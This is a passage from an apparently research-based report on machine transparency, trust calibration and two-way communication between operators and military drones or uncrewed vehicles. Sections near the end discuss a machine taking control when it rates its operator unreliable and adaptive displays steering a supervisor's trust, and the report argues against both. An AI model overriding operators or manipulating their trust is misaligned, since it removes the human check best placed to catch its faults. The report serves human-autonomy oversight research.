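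The drone could be about 350 metres off to one side when it reaches the truck. If every compass error up to two degrees is equally likely, the chance that the truck's reported position will be in view is 200/350 = 57%. The drone could instead detour over a bridge on its map and correct its position estimate there. The bridge is 3 kilometres from the truck, so the error on arrival would be at most 105 metres, well within the camera's view. But the detour would leave only 5 minutes of battery at landing instead of 9, and a rule in the drone's software requires 8.

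| SAT level | The drone's report | What the operator can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellite position lost five minutes ago. Flying by compass and speed. Truck 4 km ahead on direct route. | Whether to continue the mission or call the drone back |
| 2 | Bridge detour would correct the position. Rejected because battery at landing would be 5 minutes and the rule requires 8. | Whether the battery rule should apply today |
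| 3 | Direct route has a 57% chance of bringing the truck's reported position into view. Bridge route is almost certain to do so if the camera recognizes the bridge. Both figures assume no unexpected wind. | Which route is better, or whether to send a scouting team instead |

At level 1, an operator who knows about a patrol on the road can call the drone back, but one who knows of no reason to intervene will probably let it fly on. Level 2 shows the operator a constraint that they may be able to remove. If a recovery team is waiting nearby, 5 minutes of battery is plenty. But without level 3, the operator doesn't know how much the detour would improve the chance of finding the truck, and may not order it. With only levels 1 and 3, the operator can see that the bridge route is better but not why the drone rejected it, and might order the detour without realizing that it uses up the battery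 reserve.

The level 3 report is only as reliable as its assumptions. A crosswind of 2 metres per second that the drone can't measure would push it 400 metres sideways over the remaining 200 seconds, which is more than the compass error. If the report lists its assumptions, an operator who can feel the wind can discount the 57% figure.

The wording of a likelihood can also change the decision. A 57% chance of success is the same as a 43% chance of failure, but people tend to take more risks when choosing between losses than between gains. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success. They also suggest ranges or pictures in place of single probabilities, though they admit that research on how to show uncertainty is unclear. In one air traffic experiment they describe, a picture of the uncertainty worked better than a single probability, but adding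 the projected flight path did not significantly improve accuracy.

Showing predicted outcomes may affect how much responsibility operators take, as well as their accuracy. In Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive rescue decisions, people took on more moral responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences. That is a reason to show predicted outcomes (level 3) to someone authorizing a strike, even if seeing them doesn't change the decision.

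### The Army Research Laboratory experiments

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several tests of the model. In one, people worked with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. They watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Every participant used four versions of the display. The simplest showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time, and the third added its predicted resource use and arrival time. The fourth also marked how uncertain the information was.

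Participants were better at answering questions about what the robot would do next when the display included predictions. They also understood the robot's reasons better than when the display showed those reasons alone. Perhaps seeing that a route would save ten minutes made it clearer why a robot in a hurry had chosen it. These effects were modest, with the display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in awareness scores and 10% in trust. The participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether their increased trust was better calibrated.

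A second project, IMPACT, did test decisions about advice. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues, describes an experiment in which college students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's wishes. A student who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

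Students were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display. The 2018 review describes this as better calibrated trust, although accepting and rejecting are acts of reliance rather than trust. Students also rated the agent as more trustworthy with this display, and their workload and response time did not increase.

The agent's mistakes came from facts it didn't have, so it could not have warned the students about them. The display presumably helped by showing what the agent had considered. A student who knew that the commander wanted a quiet approach could read that a plan used the fastest vehicle and see what the agent had missed. The experiment supports the idea that seeing a machine's reasons helps an operator who knows something relevant that the machine doesn't. An operator who knows no more than the machine would have less to check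 those reasons against.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but this time the students took longer to respond.

| | Autonomous Squad Member | IMPACT, original experiment | IMPACT, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays compared (SAT levels) | 1; 1+2; 1+2+3; 1+2+3 and uncertainty | 1; 1+2; 1+2+3 including uncertainty | 1+2; 1+2+3; 1+2+3 and uncertainty |
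| Best result | Awareness best with 1+2+3, no further gain from uncertainty | Decisions best with fullest display | Decisions best with fullest display |
| Response time | No decisions to time | No increase | Increased |
| Workload | No difference | No increase | No increase |
| Trust | Highest with 1+2+3 | Increased with transparency | Trust in the agent's analysis increased with transparency |

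The difference in response time may come from the interface. The repeat study moved most of the information from the map to a separate area below it, so students may have spent longer looking back and forth between the two.

### Uncertainty and flat trust ratings

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarizes two studies and reports that trust increased with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty information to the display did not increase it further. A display should help operators calibrate their trust rather than maximize it, so this result does not mean that the uncertainty information failed.

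Suppose an agent recommends eight plans and five are right. An operator who can't tell them apart should trust each one at 62.5%. Now suppose the agent marks four of the plans as uncertain. All four unmarked plans are right, but only one of the marked plans is. A well-calibrated operator would trust the unmarked plans at 100% and the marked ones at 25%. The average is still 62.5%, so a single trust rating at the end would show no change, even though the operator now knows which plans to check.

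Ratings would also stay flat if people ignored the uncertainty information, so researchers have to look at decisions as well. In the IMPACT replication, decisions improved when uncertainty information was added, which suggests that the students used it. With the Autonomous Squad Member, adding it improved neither trust nor awareness, and people may have had no use for it.

People may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, it seemed less usable to operators, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. A designer who chose displays based on users' preferences could therefore remove the information about uncertainty.

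### Later tests and reviews

Later experiments outside the Army's programme give more support for showing an aid's reasons than for showing its confidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed which environmental factors the aid had considered and how they would affect both vehicles. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

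About half of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels brought no overall benefit. Students used them, rejecting more recommendations when confidence was low, but they rejected more right ones as well as more wrong ones.

An invented example shows how those changes can cancel out. Of 100 recommendations with low confidence, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The label makes an operator more cautious. The operator now accepts 80% of the right ones instead of 90%, which loses 6 good decisions, and rejects 65% of the wrong ones instead of 50%, which gains 6. The operator is more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. A low-confidence label is a reason to check a recommendation, but it doesn't indicate what to check.

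Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a similar contrast in a simulated ship, where an aid recommended turning left or right to avoid another vessel. In an earlier study, people followed such an aid only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They were especially reluctant to turn left, which broke the collision rules they had learned. The researchers then made the aid take those rules into account and explained this to 72 students before the new experiment. The students followed the aid more often and steered more safely than people in the earlier study.

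People might have followed the new aid more often even without the explanation, because it favored right turns, which they had already been more willing to make. A fair test would give the same aid to two groups and explain it to only one. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed confidence ratings to half of the participants, but the ratings did not help. The correlation between trust and following the advice was fairly low in both experiments.

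Reviews disagree about how much transparency helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found a generally beneficial trend across 17 experiments, though results varied by task and type of machine. According to Pharmer and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. But Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves performance on average.

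These results are compatible if the effect depends heavily on what a display shows. Studies have used "transparency" for raw sensor data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm, so we can't learn much about any one of them from an average across them all. The task matters too, since Verhagen found that the effects of transparency and explanations changed with how much the person and the machine depended on each other to do the work.

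### The cost in attention

Operators often need information most when they have the least time to read it. A review of research on autonomous ships by Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe actions by human controllers cluster in emergencies and when control passes between machine and person. A fuller display gives controllers more to read at those times.

Suppose an operator supervises four drones and each sends a new report every 30 seconds. If a level 1 report takes 2 seconds to read, the operator spends 8 of every 30 seconds reading. If a report covering all three levels takes 8 seconds, reading all four takes 32 seconds, which is longer than the interval between reports. The operator would have to skip some reports and might miss an important one.

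The experiments gave mixed results on how serious this is. Fuller displays did not slow participants in the original IMPACT experiment, and they sped them up in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, perhaps because the students no longer had to work out the aid's reasons. But the IMPACT repeat found slower responses, and a 2014 study of an automated target classifier by Helldin and colleagues found slower decisions and higher workload. In most of these tasks, dealing with the advice was the participant's main job, whereas a drone operator may also be listening to a radio and watching for incoming fire.

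*Adaptable Automation Transparency* found that letting people choose how much to see did not make their use of automation more accurate in either of two experiments. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. A wrong estimate could lead the system to hide a warning from an operator who had time to read it.

Teaching operators the machine's reasoning before the mission would help keep that reasoning from an enemy, and it also saves the operators' attention during the mission. In a study by Pharmer and colleagues, students read about the aid's rules in advance and had nothing extra to read during the 8 seconds they had to act on its advice. A drone operator who had learned the battery rule would need only a two-word note that the rule had blocked a detour.

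### Convincing explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their group's earlier studies, fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the aid. People also became better at telling right advice from wrong, mostly by accepting more of the right advice and partly by rejecting more of the wrong advice. But in an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a fuller display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

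An improvement in accuracy can hide a greater danger. In a hypothetical comparison of two displays, the aid is right in 75 cases out of 100.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75 | 10 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 69 of 75 | 13 of 25 | 82 | 12 |

With the reasons, the operator rejects nine fewer correct recommendations but accepts two more wrong ones, a net gain of seven correct decisions. That is worthwhile when choosing between delivery routes, but the reasons do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. This could easily be the case when the advice is to fire.

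The Army's RoboLeader experiments show that adding detail to an explanation can remove its benefit. Participants guided a convoy while a software agent suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and some saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the routes, the reason alone made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically, and they chose better routes. With the age added, they did about as badly as people who saw no reason, and both of those groups reported more trust in the agent than the group that saw the reason alone.

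The age of a fog report is useful because fog may lift in an hour, but "1 hour" could also mean that the fog is an hour away. The wording "fog reported one hour ago, may have cleared" might have preserved the benefit, though the experiment didn't test it. In a follow-up where participants had information about both routes, explanations seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

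Designers can respond by showing the evidence for and against a recommendation, and by putting the alternative next to it. This requires the machine to have evidence against its own advice. A drone that has not detected that its position is spoofed would report the false position at level 1, give sound reasons based on that position at level 2, and predict success at level 3.

### Reported reasons and actual causes

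Level 2 is useful only if the reasons on the display are the ones that produced the action. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. In the drone example, a faithful explanation is easy to give because a written rule compared 5 minutes with 8 and rejected the detour, and the software can report that comparison exactly.

In several of the experiments, the machine's stated reasons matched its advice. The ship aid that Pharmer and colleagues built added up penalties for danger, delay and breaking the collision rules, and recommended the turn with the lower total. Verhagen's simulated rescue robots followed written rules. In IMPACT, the experimenters used a simulated agent whose displays they could reconfigure. The results therefore show how people use such reasons, but not what happens when the stated reasons are plausible but false.

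Software that learns from examples is harder to explain. A neural network calculates its output from a very large number of adjustable values, and none of them has to correspond to a reason a person would recognize. A designer can add a second program that describes the network's decisions in words, but its description may sound sensible and still give the wrong reason. For instance, a ground robot might turn away from a field and report "soft ground" when its network had reacted to a shadow.

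Engineers can test this by changing the stated cause and keeping everything else the same. They could take 100 recordings in which the robot reported "soft ground", edit the images so that the ground looks firm, and run the software again. If the robot still turned away in 70 of them, soft ground was not necessary for those turns. Soft ground and the shadow might each have been enough to cause a turn, so engineers would also have to remove the shadow and see what changed. Edited images can also look unlike anything in the training data, which may itself alter the robot's behaviour.

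An unfaithful reason is harmful because operators act on it. In the drone example, level 2 was useful because the operator could waive the battery rule and get a better route. An operator who tells the robot that the ground is firm will expect it to cross the field. If a shadow caused the turn, the robot will turn away again, or the operator will send it on a long detour around ground it could have crossed.

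This problem affects Levels 1 and 3 less because people can check them without knowing how the software works. Testers can compare a reported position with the true one and predicted chances of success with results, as they do with an aid's stated confidence. Many drones will probably combine written rules for planning with a learned network for recognizing objects. Such a drone could accurately report that the battery rule blocked the bridge route, but not necessarily why its network identified a particular shape as a bridge. If the display marked which reasons came from rules and which came from a separate description of the network, the operator would at least know which ones to doubt.

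### Students, simulators and enemies

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. The students in the 2024 experiment could earn at most 30 Australian dollars for good performance, and Pharmer and colleagues' participants in the ship task took part online for course credit. Fear and tiredness could make a full display harder to use than it was for a rested student, but they could also make a clear reason more valuable, since a frightened operator is less able to work it out alone. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

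Some researchers have studied conditions closer to real work. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Working with the Rotterdam fire brigade, Verhagen built a physical robot that suggests and explains where it will go next as it searches a building. It was meant to help firefighters when smoke makes it hard to steer by camera, a problem similar to the one drone operators face when their video freezes. However, only one firefighting expert evaluated the system, using video recordings.

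The lack of an adversary is harder to fix with more realistic equipment. In IMPACT, students did well by comparing the agent's reasons with outside information, which was always right. If an enemy had planted the intelligence report, the same display would have helped students see that the report conflicted with the agent's reasons and then reject a good plan.

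## What the human shows the machine

In the IMPACT experiments, students sometimes had information about the commander's intent that the software agent lacked. They could reject the agent's recommended plan, but they could not give it the missing information so that it could produce a better one. Mutual transparency would let operators share their goals, reasons and knowledge with the machine, whose software would use them in planning.

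Operators already send orders, but an order such as "turn back" usually covers only the next action. A report that a friendly patrol is on the road between the bridge and the farm affects every route and strike the drone's software considers until the patrol moves. The report goes out of date when the patrol leaves, and the drone will keep avoiding the road if nobody sends an update.

### What a machine may need to know

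| What the machine needs | Example | How it can get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and priorities | Finding the truck matters more than recovering the drone | A spoken or typed statement, or a ranking on a screen | The software misinterprets the words |
| Constraints | Stay west of the river; ignore the battery rule today | A line drawn on a map, or a box to tick | The operator forgets to lift the constraint later |
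| Facts from other sources | A patrol has moved up to the road | A statement, a mark on a map, or a datalink | The fact is old, mistaken or planted by the enemy |
| Attention and workload | The operator is busy with another drone | Response times, eye movements or body sensors | A slow reply may come from a bad radio link |
| Current reliance | The operator accepts every route without opening the map | A record of what the operator accepts, rejects and checks | The same act can have several reasons |

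An operator can state almost any fact, but this takes time and the software has to understand the statement. Ticking a box is quicker and harder to misread, but it covers only what the designers foresaw. Behaviour and body sensors require nothing extra from the operator, which makes them attractive in combat, but they are the hardest to interpret and can't convey information about the patrol.

### The two-way SAT model

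The 2018 review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extends the Army's SAT model to both partners. The human and the machine each share their goals and actions, their reasoning, the outcomes they expect, and their part in any shared task. The review calls this the Dynamic SAT model because a change at one level leads to changes at the others.

For example, if the operator waives the battery rule that led the drone to reject a detour over a bridge, the software should switch to that detour. If the screen still shows the direct route, the operator knows that something else is blocking the detour.

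In this model, the human has a "privileged loop" into the machine's decisions, and can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a prediction at any time. The machine can only give the human information. According to the review, this exchange should let each partner correct the other's errors. It should also reduce information overload, because operators could specify what they need.

In 2018 these benefits were still predictions, because the experiments in the review had tested only what the machine showed the human. The Autonomous Squad Member went slightly further by displaying what the robot had inferred about the squad's actions. Soldiers could have spotted a wrong inference on the display, but the researchers had not yet added controls for changing the robot's priorities.

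### Trust as a relationship

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) presents another two-way account, the relational view of Chiou and Lee (2021), in which trust develops as person and machine repeatedly act, respond to each other and experience the outcome. The machine's directability and responsivity matter as well as its reliability. Directability is each partner's ability to influence the other's behaviour, and responsivity is how well the machine adapts to the person and the situation. A drone that displays its battery rule is transparent. It is also directable if the operator can waive the rule, and responsive if it then replans to suit the mission.

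The National Academies committee notes that most research on trust assumes a shared goal, although goals can diverge in a fast-changing fight. For instance, the battery rule protects the drone, while the operator wants to find the truck. Chiou and Lee distinguish coordination, the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, from cooperation, in which a partner gives up some of its own goal for the team's. By that definition, a drone that uses its battery reserve at the operator's request is cooperating, even though its designers decided in advance that it would comply.

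The committee also argues that calibrated trust is not enough for good performance, and that it makes no difference when person and machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Suppose an operator and a drone's software look through the same camera and misidentify the same 30 vehicles out of 100. Relying on either gives 70 correct answers, however well the operator's trust is calibrated. To do better, they need a fact from elsewhere, such as the patrol's position. The operator therefore has a good reason to share facts even if the machine never estimates the operator's trust.

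### Predicting an operator's trust

A machine that adapts to its operator's trust has to estimate it, because it can't observe an attitude. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, calculate the estimate from the machine's record of successes and failures. They represent trust after task *i* by a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. The first, *α*, grows with good experiences and the second, *β*, with bad ones. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

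*t̂ᵢ* = *αᵢ* / (*αᵢ* + *βᵢ*).

After each task, one of the two numbers increases:

- After a success, *αᵢ* = *αᵢ₋₁* + *wˢ* and *β* stays the same.
- After a failure, *βᵢ* = *βᵢ₋₁* + *wᶠ* and *α* stays the same.

The weights *wˢ* and *wᶠ* and the starting values differ from person to person. The software fits them to ratings the operator gives during training, guided by data from earlier operators. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set *wˢ* = 20 and *wᶠ* = 50, so a failure counts more than a success. Here is a short run with those weights and invented starting values.

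| Event | *α* | *β* | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Success | 120 | 50 | 71% |
| Success | 140 | 50 | 74% |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 58% |
| Success | 160 | 100 | 62% |
| Success | 180 | 100 | 64% |

After the failure, it takes seven successes in a row to bring trust back to 74%. In this model, a failure also lowers trust more when trust is already high, a pattern that *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found in people who watched a robot clear a table.

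If the machine's reliability *r* stays constant, predicted trust settles at

*r wˢ* / [*r wˢ* + (1 − *r*) *wᶠ*].

With the weights above, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 18 / (18 + 5) = 78%, and trust in one that succeeds 60% of the time settles at 38%. Trust matches the machine's true reliability only if the two weights are equal. If the model is right, some operators will keep under-trusting a machine no matter how long they work with it.

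The model also responds slowly to jamming. After 90 successes in 100 clear flights, *α* is 1,900 and *β* is 550, so predicted trust is 78%. If jamming then cuts reliability to 60% and six of the next ten flights succeed, predicted trust falls only to 73%. An operator who knew about the jamming might have lost trust before the first of those flights. In that case, software using this model would overestimate the operator's trust when an accurate estimate mattered most.

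### How well the predictions fit real people

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones. The drones' threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every trial. The model's typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, significantly lower than that of earlier models. Guo and Yang also used the model to identify three types of people, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The model's accuracy is good for a stable task, but its equations assume constant reliability, so the result is weak evidence about missions with intermittent jamming.

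In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise simulated robots searching for survivors. Their model lets trust respond differently to good and bad performance. About 59% of the participants gained and lost trust at roughly the same rate, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite.

The researchers fitted the models to each person's first full session and used them to predict the second. For two of the three groups, the group model had a smaller worst error than the individual models. Williams and colleagues think the individual models fitted the first session too closely, because people responded differently in the second, after only a 30-second rest. A model fitted to a soldier on a training range could easily be less accurate in combat.

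### Acting on the estimate

The model in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) also links trust to behaviour and changes the display in response. Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. If *p* is the chance of gunmen, a search in light armour takes 3 + 20*p* seconds on average, so heavy armour is faster on average when *p* is above 20%.

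The model treats the participant's trust as either low or high, and does the same for workload. It can't observe either directly, so it works in three steps:

1. It updates the probability that trust is high, based on whether the robot's last recommendation was right, what the robot now recommends and how much the display shows.
2. It corrects that probability according to whether the person accepts the new recommendation. Response time provides similar evidence about workload.
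3. It chooses how much to show next, weighing the benefit of more information against the extra workload.

The first two steps follow from Bayes' rule. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of trust level *s* before the update, *a* is what the robot did and *o* is what the person did, the new probability is

*b′*(*s′*) = *P*(*o* | *s′*) × Σₛ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% probability that a person's trust is high when the robot makes a mistake. After a mistake, high trust stays high 60% of the time and low trust becomes high 10% of the time, so the probability of high trust is now 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. The person then rejects the next recommendation, which people with high trust do 10% of the time and people with low trust 60%. The probability of high trust falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.33) = 12%, and the software might show more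 evidence with its next recommendation. If the person had accepted, the probability would have risen to 65%.

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of this method on people, along with an aid that did not adapt, and report that changing the display in this way can optimize the team's performance. The result supports part of the two-way idea in a task with a clear score.

The method assumes that trust alone determines whether people accept advice, which is often false in combat. The model would wrongly estimate the trust of both a drone pilot under orders to steer by hand and an air defence officer with no time to check. An operator who rejects a route because of the patrol would get a longer explanation of the route, even though the software lacks the patrol's position. A "new information" button next to the reject button would distinguish such rejections from distrust better than a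 more elaborate model.

Acceptance may also mean different things in different groups. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021), a summary for the US Army, describes an experiment with participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that did not explain itself. A model fitted to one group might classify this acceptance as high trust when it partly reflects a custom of not openly refusing.

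### When an order conflicts with the machine's sensors

Suppose an operator orders an uncrewed supply vehicle to cross a bridge, and the vehicle's laser scanner detects a gap in the deck. The operator may know that engineers covered the gap an hour ago with a steel plate, which the scanner has missed, or may be relying on an old photograph that doesn't show the gap. The order may also come from an enemy who has captured a control station.

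| Behind the order | If the vehicle obeys | If it asks and shows the scan | If it stops and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator knows more | It crosses safely | It crosses after a short delay | The supplies arrive late for no reason |
| The operator is mistaken | It falls into the gap | The operator probably changes the order | It is safe unless waiting there is dangerous |
| The sender is an impostor | The enemy destroys or captures it | The impostor confirms the order | The enemy has immobilized it |

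Software could treat the order to cross as evidence that the bridge is passable and weigh it against the scanner's reading that it is not. Suppose that the bridge was as likely to be passable as not before either report, that the operator is right about bridges 95% of the time, and that the scanner is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds that the bridge is passable are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. If there is also a 10% chance that the sender is an impostor who would order the crossing in any case, the probability drops to 42%.

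These sums leave out the fact that an order is a decision as well as a report. A commander may know that the bridge has a one in three chance of failing and still want the vehicle to try, because a unit on the other side is running out of ammunition. No estimate of the bridge's condition can show that the commander is wrong to take that risk. The vehicle's software has to establish whether the operator has seen the evidence of the gap, and the simplest way is to ask.

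Whether a machine that makes such estimates "trusts" its operator depends on the definition. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, held by someone with something to lose. The vehicle has a programmed goal and the enemy can destroy it, but there is no reason to think it has an attitude to its operator. "Estimated reliability of an input" describes what the software has. This term also avoids implying that the machine may disobey an operator it doesn't trust, as a soldier might disobey a commander. A low reliability estimate should only lead the machine to request more confirmation, not put it in charge.

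The main argument for deferring to the operator is that people usually know more about the mission's purpose and answer for its results. The enemy may also have deceived the machine's sensors. If a vehicle refused every order that its scanner contradicted, an enemy could stop it by fooling the scanner. Asking the operator to confirm an order catches honest mistakes, but it takes time and requires a working link. An operator who gets too many questions may start to confirm without reading them. To catch an impostor, the confirmation would have to come over a separate channel or from another person. A machine can pause safely if it is a parked ground vehicle, but not if it is an aircraft short of fuel.

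A sensible rule would make the checks on an order depend on what it could cause. An order to stop might need weaker proof of its sender than an order to strike, and an order to fire on something the machine's sensors identify as friendly would need a second confirmation.

In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) make the machine always subordinate to its supervisor, as a soldier is to a commander. People agree before the mission on who decides what. A machine may avoid a collision without waiting for permission, and people can take back control to prevent friendly fire. Against an incoming missile, the operator may override the system until a time limit, after which it fires automatically. In that case, the operator's authority consists mostly of having accepted the arrangement beforehand. The comparison with soldiers is imperfect, since armies expect soldiers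 to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Designers can build in a few fixed prohibitions, but a machine can't judge lawfulness in general.

Human authority is worth keeping even though operators make mistakes. A machine that took control whenever it estimated that its operator was unreliable would remove the person best placed to notice the machine's faults, based on estimates that are uncertain even in a simulator.

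### Monitoring soldiers

Guo and Yang avoid body sensors because these can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. Combat makes both problems worse. Suppose half of the operators are overloaded, and in a quiet laboratory a heart-rate monitor flags 90% of them and 10% of the others. Then 90% of its flags are right. Under fire, nearly everyone's heart races. If the monitor then flags 95% of the overloaded operators and 70% of the others, only 58% of its flags are right, compared with 50% if it flagged operators at random.

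Soldiers may also find it hard to refuse monitoring. Commanders could use the data to judge their courage or fitness, which would give soldiers a reason to hide what they feel. *TIP* (2023), a model of how trust in robots spreads through a team, assumes that people report their trust truthfully to teammates. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment, but less so if a low rating could end up in a soldier's file.

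Recording response times and accepted recommendations is less intrusive, since the system needs much of this information anyway. A button marked "busy" is less intrusive still, and lets the operator decide what to disclose. But an overloaded operator may forget to press it, so it can't entirely replace monitoring.

### Steering the supervisor

Akash and colleagues adjust the display to improve performance. Williams and colleagues plan to go further and let an autonomous system guide its supervisor's trust "towards an appropriate equilibrium". Someone has to decide what level of trust is appropriate, and if the system calculates that level from an estimate of its own reliability, an undetected fault will make it wrong.

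A drone's software might estimate its own reliability at 90% and its operator's trust at 60%, then display more evidence in its favour to close the gap. If an enemy is spoofing the drone's navigation, and the operator has begun to doubt the drone because the landmarks look wrong, the display works against the only functioning check. According to Chen's summary, displays of predicted outcomes may cause over-trust in an unreliable agent, so a system could raise trust in this way without showing anything it had calculated to be false.

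The enemy could exploit such models too. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled how people chose between an instant search cue that was right 70% of the time and a perfect one from a human commander that took five seconds. The model bases each choice on memories of similar cases, and it matched people's decisions well. The paper then uses the model to study how an adversary might disrupt trust, for example by making the aid less accurate without changing the information displayed about it. An accurate model of operators would help an enemy choose when to cause such failures.

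Designers can limit the steering by telling operators that the display adapts, keeping warnings and contrary evidence on the screen at all times, and letting the software postpone only minor details. These limits reduce the benefit of adapting the display, because a busy operator would still have to look at every warning. Designers can also test whether an adaptive display leads people to accept more wrong advice.

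### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to centring two-way exchange on trust. They describe a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm approaching. A decision tool recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The tool was right about the distance, but waiting or turning back might have been better.

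Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense in "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes and someone can establish the right answer. In "large-world" problems, the goals and options are partly unknown. There may be no correct answer to measure trust against, and working with an AI system may change what the person wants. They therefore want people and AI systems to examine together the choice, the strategy for making it, and the goals and alternatives that define the problem.

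Combat contains both kinds of problem. Identifying a vehicle as the truck in the photograph is a small-world problem. Deciding whether to keep pursuing the truck after a patrol and some civilians have appeared on the road is closer to a large-world one, and a well-calibrated estimate of the drone's accuracy won't settle it. The argument supports sharing goals and reasons more than tracking the operator's trust. It is weaker when time is short, because a Patriot crew with a minute to respond can't reconsider the purpose of the mission.

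Benk and Sokol also claim less than their paper's title suggests. They accept that trust matters and object only to using calibration beyond its proper scope. They report no experiment and admit that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in injury.

### Learning in both directions

The most ambitious proposals would have person and machine learn from each other throughout an operation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a simulation with six changing quantities, which are human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness, the human's trust, the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. Explanations from the AI raise human expertise, and feedback from the human raises AI competence. Authority changes at the rate

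*k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*,

where *T* is trust, *S* is shared awareness and *σ* is uncertainty in the environment.

The model was applied to a hypothetical cyber-attack on a coastal city's air defences. A planner and an AI system had an hour to weigh the military advantage against harm to civilians, such as broken hospital data links. Expertise, competence and trust rose for the first half hour. Then trust collapsed because uncertainty was high, and the AI lost its authority. The expected advantage outweighed the expected harm for only 44% of the hour, so the attack failed the legal test and the planners would have had to delay, change or abandon it.

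Maathuis and Cools call the model effective because it reproduces the behaviour military doctrine would expect, but they wrote the rules that produce this behaviour, and no people took part. The model can also break the scenario's policy, which requires authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes. At the starting values, authority changes at a rate of 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so it rises. It would still rise slightly if uncertainty jumped from 0.35 to 1. Under this equation, an operator who over-trusts the AI gives it more authority when caution is most needed.

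Some evidence on co-learning comes from human participants. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 study by van den Bosch and colleagues in which people worked with a robot on a simulated urban search and rescue task. Structured co-learning exercises helped the participants understand the robot, but that understanding did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

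## Communicating when messages are scarce, late or dangerous to send

Operators and machines can learn from each other only if their messages get through. In combat, each message uses radio capacity that another may need, may be out of date when it arrives, and can reveal the sender's position to the enemy. Operators and machines therefore both have to ration what they share and work out what it means when the other sends nothing.

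### Capacity, delay and exposure

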